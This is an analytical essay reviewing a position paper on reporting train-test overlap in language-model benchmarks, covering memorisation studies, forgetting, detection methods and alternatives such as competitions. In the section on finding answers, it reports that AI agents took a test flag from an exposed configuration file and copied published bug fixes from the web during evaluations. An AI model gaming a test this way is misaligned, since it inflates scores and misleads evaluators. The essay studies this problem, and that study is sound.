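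There is better evidence than the tweet that GPT-4 had memorised older problems. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested it on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before its training cutoff in September 2021 and 1,378 from after it. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, and controlled for the problem's difficulty. Among the older problems, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of that count was associated with a 4.5% rise in the odds of passing a test case. Among the newer ones, the count made no difference. If popular problems were simply easier, the pattern should have continued after the cutoff. But the effect is modest, and GPT-4 was no better at recalling the titles of popular problems than those of less popular ones.

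In the paper's other case, Claude 3.5 gave memorised answers to broken Capture The Flag exercises, in which the answer is a secret string called a flag. Zhang and colleagues argue that overlap statistics would have made the role of overlap clear. Their argument is more plausible here than in the Codeforces case, because Anthropic had published no overlap analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST, the US standards agency, also reports that many challenges in Cybench, a collection of Capture The Flag exercises, have solutions online.

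But an overlap figure for all of Cybench would show only that some solutions were in the training data. Transluce searched the records of the model's attempts and found that it was using those solutions. A few broken exercises also don't show how much of Anthropic's wider progress in hacking exercises came from memory.

Models can also find answers that were never in their training data. NIST's testers discovered that AI agents had taken a Cybench flag from a configuration file that someone had accidentally left within reach. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had an auditor examine 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on software bugs that programmers had already fixed. In 57% of them, the model found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's version history. A developer could truthfully report zero overlap for such a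 test, and the score would still be misleading.

Newer models also still recall answers from training. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that in security tests of recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, some answers had leaked into the models' workspace, and the models recalled other fixes from training.

### Practising for the test

A model can also have a low overlap figure even though its developer legitimately trained it for the test. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, and OpenAI put its overlap with the test questions at about 1%. But OpenAI also disclosed that it had included part of GSM8K's official training set in GPT-4's training data. It advised readers to treat the score as between a result on an unfamiliar task and a result after full training for that test, which is more useful to know than the 1% figure.

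Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that this kind of preparation may distort comparisons more than contamination does. They call it "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating. They took 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before and after November 2023 using this equation:

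A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to pretrain it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c marks the point at which models start to beat guessing, α is how fast they improve after that, and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the accuracy advantage of newer models at equal computing power. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

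The researchers then trained every model on the same relevant material before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. On both tests θ fell to about half a point, which was not statistically significant. Most of the newer models' advantage seems to have come from earlier training on similar material, and the older models could quickly catch up when given the same training.

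Memorised test questions could in principle explain the original gap too. To check this, the researchers used two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, in which models usually rate how likely each possible answer is as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but a large gap appeared when the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does. The questions were the same, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice rather than simply memorised more answers. This argument works well for MMLU, but it doesn't transfer directly to GSM8K, which is not a multiple-choice test.

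If Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are right, a developer could report zero overlap on every test even though much of its model's lead came from training on similar tasks. Giving every model the same training on those tasks before testing would address this more directly than reporting overlap, but outsiders can do this only with models they can train further.

### What models forget

Overlap can also matter less than a reader might fear. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and inserted questions from seven public tests into the training data, between 4 and 144 times each. They left out another 10,000 questions for comparison. The table shows the accuracy of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla after the model that popularised it.

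| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Even four copies of a question raised scores a lot, but the effect shrank as the researchers added more training data. With twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies gave the smallest model an advantage of 18 percentage points. With 15 times the amount, 12 copies gave it no detectable advantage. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the questions early and then continued training on clean text. They report that after five more Chinchilla amounts, the model had forgotten even the questions repeated 144 times.

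A similar pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. Inserting four copies of the test questions partway through training raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training time removed 87% of that gain, leaving about two points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the small-model experiment and also found substantial forgetting. Questions with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage, which the paper tentatively attributes to some other difference between the groups of questions.

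Many recent models train on far more data than the Chinchilla amount. Llama 3 70B used over ten times as much, so a few copies early in its training may have had little effect. But when the amount of data stays the same, larger models gain more from copies. When both trained on seven billion tokens, four copies raised the 124-million-parameter model's score by 5 points and the 1.6-billion-parameter model's by 20. Forgetting also requires further training, and there was none after the last stage of Olmo 3's training, which included the ZebraLogic puzzles. Bordt and colleagues note that Meta estimated overlap might have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on the PiQA test and 14 on HellaSwag.

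So a score can be informative without an overlap figure, and adding the figure doesn't always prevent the score from misleading readers. The paper's first claim is too strong if it means that no one can interpret a score without an overlap figure. However, the research on forgetting also gives a reason to ask for more than the paper does. The effect of overlap depends on how often and how late a question appeared in training, and usually only the developer can find that out.

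### What outsiders can discover

Black-box methods give outsiders some help in detecting overlap. The most rigorous one, a statistical test from *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023), uses the order of the questions. A test set is usually a file with its questions in an arbitrary order, and a model that never trained on the file should assign that order about the same probability as any other.

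They divide the file into shards, or blocks of neighbouring questions. For each shard i, they ask the model for the log probability of the questions in their published order, shuffle them many times, and calculate:

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

These differences should average about zero if the model has never seen the file, so an average clearly above zero means the model has probably memorised the published order. The method controls the false alarm rate if the order of the questions was arbitrary.

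Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. Their method easily detected every test set with at least 10 copies, and sometimes detected one with only two. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models.

The method needs log probabilities, which a company can decline to provide. It also looks for a whole file in its published order, so it would probably miss individual questions copied into forum posts. It gives no estimate of how many questions overlap. Oren and colleagues designed it to detect accidental overlap, and acknowledge that a determined developer could evade detection.

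Other methods give a model the start of a test question to see whether it completes the text, or check whether a passage contains unusually few improbable words. Zhang and colleagues reply that a developer could train its model not to reveal test text, and that the methods work only under certain conditions, for example when an item appears often enough in the training data. They still consider the methods useful for checking a developer's figures. This seems right, although a black-box test is much better at disproving a claim of zero overlap than at confirming one.

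Outsiders can sometimes detect the effect of overlap without measuring overlap itself, as Horace He and Roberts and colleagues did by comparing models' scores on old and new problems. But this works only for tests that add problems over time. It also can't rule out that some other difference between the old and new problems explains the gap in scores.

### Other ways to protect a test

Test designers can keep their questions private. Scale AI does this for its SEAL leaderboards, and OpenAI used a secret portion of HellaSwag for GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues object that everyone must then rely on one organisation's judgment that the questions are sound, unless it shares them with a trusted third party. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the private questions to the company's servers. Publishing half the questions, as the FACTS Grounding leaderboard does, is a reasonable compromise,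 because a model that does much better on the public half may have trained on it.

Benchmark designers can also keep writing new questions. LiveBench, for example, draws on recent news and research papers. The paper responds that this costs money and makes results harder to compare over time, and that the next generation of models may be trained on the new questions anyway.

An easier option is a canary string, a unique piece of text that test designers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. If a model can produce the string, it was probably trained on the test. But people can copy a question without its string, and a web page that discusses the string may contain no questions. Developers also have to choose to remove the marked files. Roberts and colleagues note that BIG-bench, the test collection that introduced canary strings, ended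 up in GPT-4's training data despite them.

Zhang and colleagues want all of these methods to continue alongside overlap reporting. Another ICML 2025 position paper, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski et al., 2025), goes further and recommends moving away from fixed public tests. It says that people should assume a test has leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model. On this view, reporting overlap cannot make a public test reliable. Sculley and colleagues prefer competitions in which many models attempt a new problem at the same time.

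Some competitions score models against answers that do not exist when the models are built. In the CAFA 5 competition, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions before laboratories had determined them. The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on software problems reported in the meantime. These designs deal with overlap much more convincingly than reporting it as a percentage does.

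Competitions are harder to use for the models in Zhang and colleagues' survey, because the safest ones run submitted models on isolated computers, and a company with a closed model would probably refuse to hand it over. Competitions can also leak. In one about detecting alien radio signals, file timestamps gave away the answers. Nearly everyone who wrote the paper arguing for competitions works for Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts them, so they have a stake in the matter.

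Companies can use this approach without handing over their models, as Anthropic did when it entered Claude in live security competitions. But developers still publish scores on fixed public tests, and Zhang and colleagues' reporting norm applies whenever they do.

### What reporting would cost

The computing required to measure overlap looks manageable, because one pass through the training data can cover many tests and takes much less computing than training a model on the same data. Writer, a much smaller company than OpenAI or Google, did this for 27 test sets. A developer would need another pass for any test it added later, which could become tedious but hardly prohibitive.

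Trade secrecy is a serious objection to publishing the training data, but a weak one to publishing the percentage of test data that overlaps with it. Under Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the training data never leaves the company. Competitors might learn a little about its sources, but they would not get the documents or learn how the company combined them.

Legal risk is a stronger objection to reporting overlap. Several public tests use copyrighted material, such as news articles. If a developer reported high overlap with a test made from one newspaper's articles, the publisher could suspect that the developer had copied them. The developer's lawyers might reasonably object to reporting it. But the proposed norm applies only to tests whose results the developer chooses to publish, and many of the most popular tests consist of mathematics or programming problems, where this risk is probably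 smaller.

The biggest drawback of reporting may be commercial. A company that reports 25% overlap gives critics a reason to discount its score, while a rival that reports nothing does not. This helps explain why few developers took up the shared script. A reporting norm would reduce the disadvantage if most developers followed it, but the first to report would still face it.

### Would the figures deserve trust?

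The comparison with confidence intervals makes overlap figures sound more useful than they are. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. The usual 95% interval is 80% plus or minus about 2.5 points:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.025

Anyone can calculate a benchmark score's sampling error from the score and the number of questions. No similar formula converts train-test overlap into an error in the score, as OpenAI's results for GPT-4 show.

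| Test | Questions marked as overlapping | Score on all questions | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 25% | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| LSAT, multiple choice | 39% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 82% | 72.7% | 60.0% |

On the LSAT and the GRE, GPT-4 did better on the questions without a match. Training on a question is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the matching questions were probably harder, or the matches meant little. The English Literature result looks more worrying, but only ten of its questions had no match. Training on the matching questions may also have improved GPT-4's answers to the others, as in the MuSR experiment. Bordt and colleagues found that every commonly used test they examined had near-duplicate questions, or questions that gave away the answers to others.

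An overlap figure is like a declaration of a conflict of interest in a medical paper. Readers learn where to be careful but not how wrong the result is, and they have to rely on the honesty of whoever reports the overlap. OpenAI, for example, thought it unlikely that any particular exam question was in GPT-4's post-training data, but did not check.

Publishing a figure doesn't guarantee people will read it correctly, either. Oren and colleagues cite the GPT-4 report as a release with no contamination study, although the report's appendices contain one. Zhang and colleagues found the study but misdescribed the Codeforces score. If specialists make these mistakes, developers should put overlap figures next to the scores, where readers will see them.

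Still, a published figure is better than none because critics can test it. If a developer reports zero overlap and the question-order test finds a memorised file, the developer has to explain the discrepancy. If it had reported nothing, it would have no claim to defend. This is a good reason to think reporting would make trust better justified, even if some figures are wrong.

The main weakness of Zhang and colleagues' protocol is that the developer runs one step in private, and outsiders can't check it. An independent auditor could run that step on the developer's computers while keeping the training data private.
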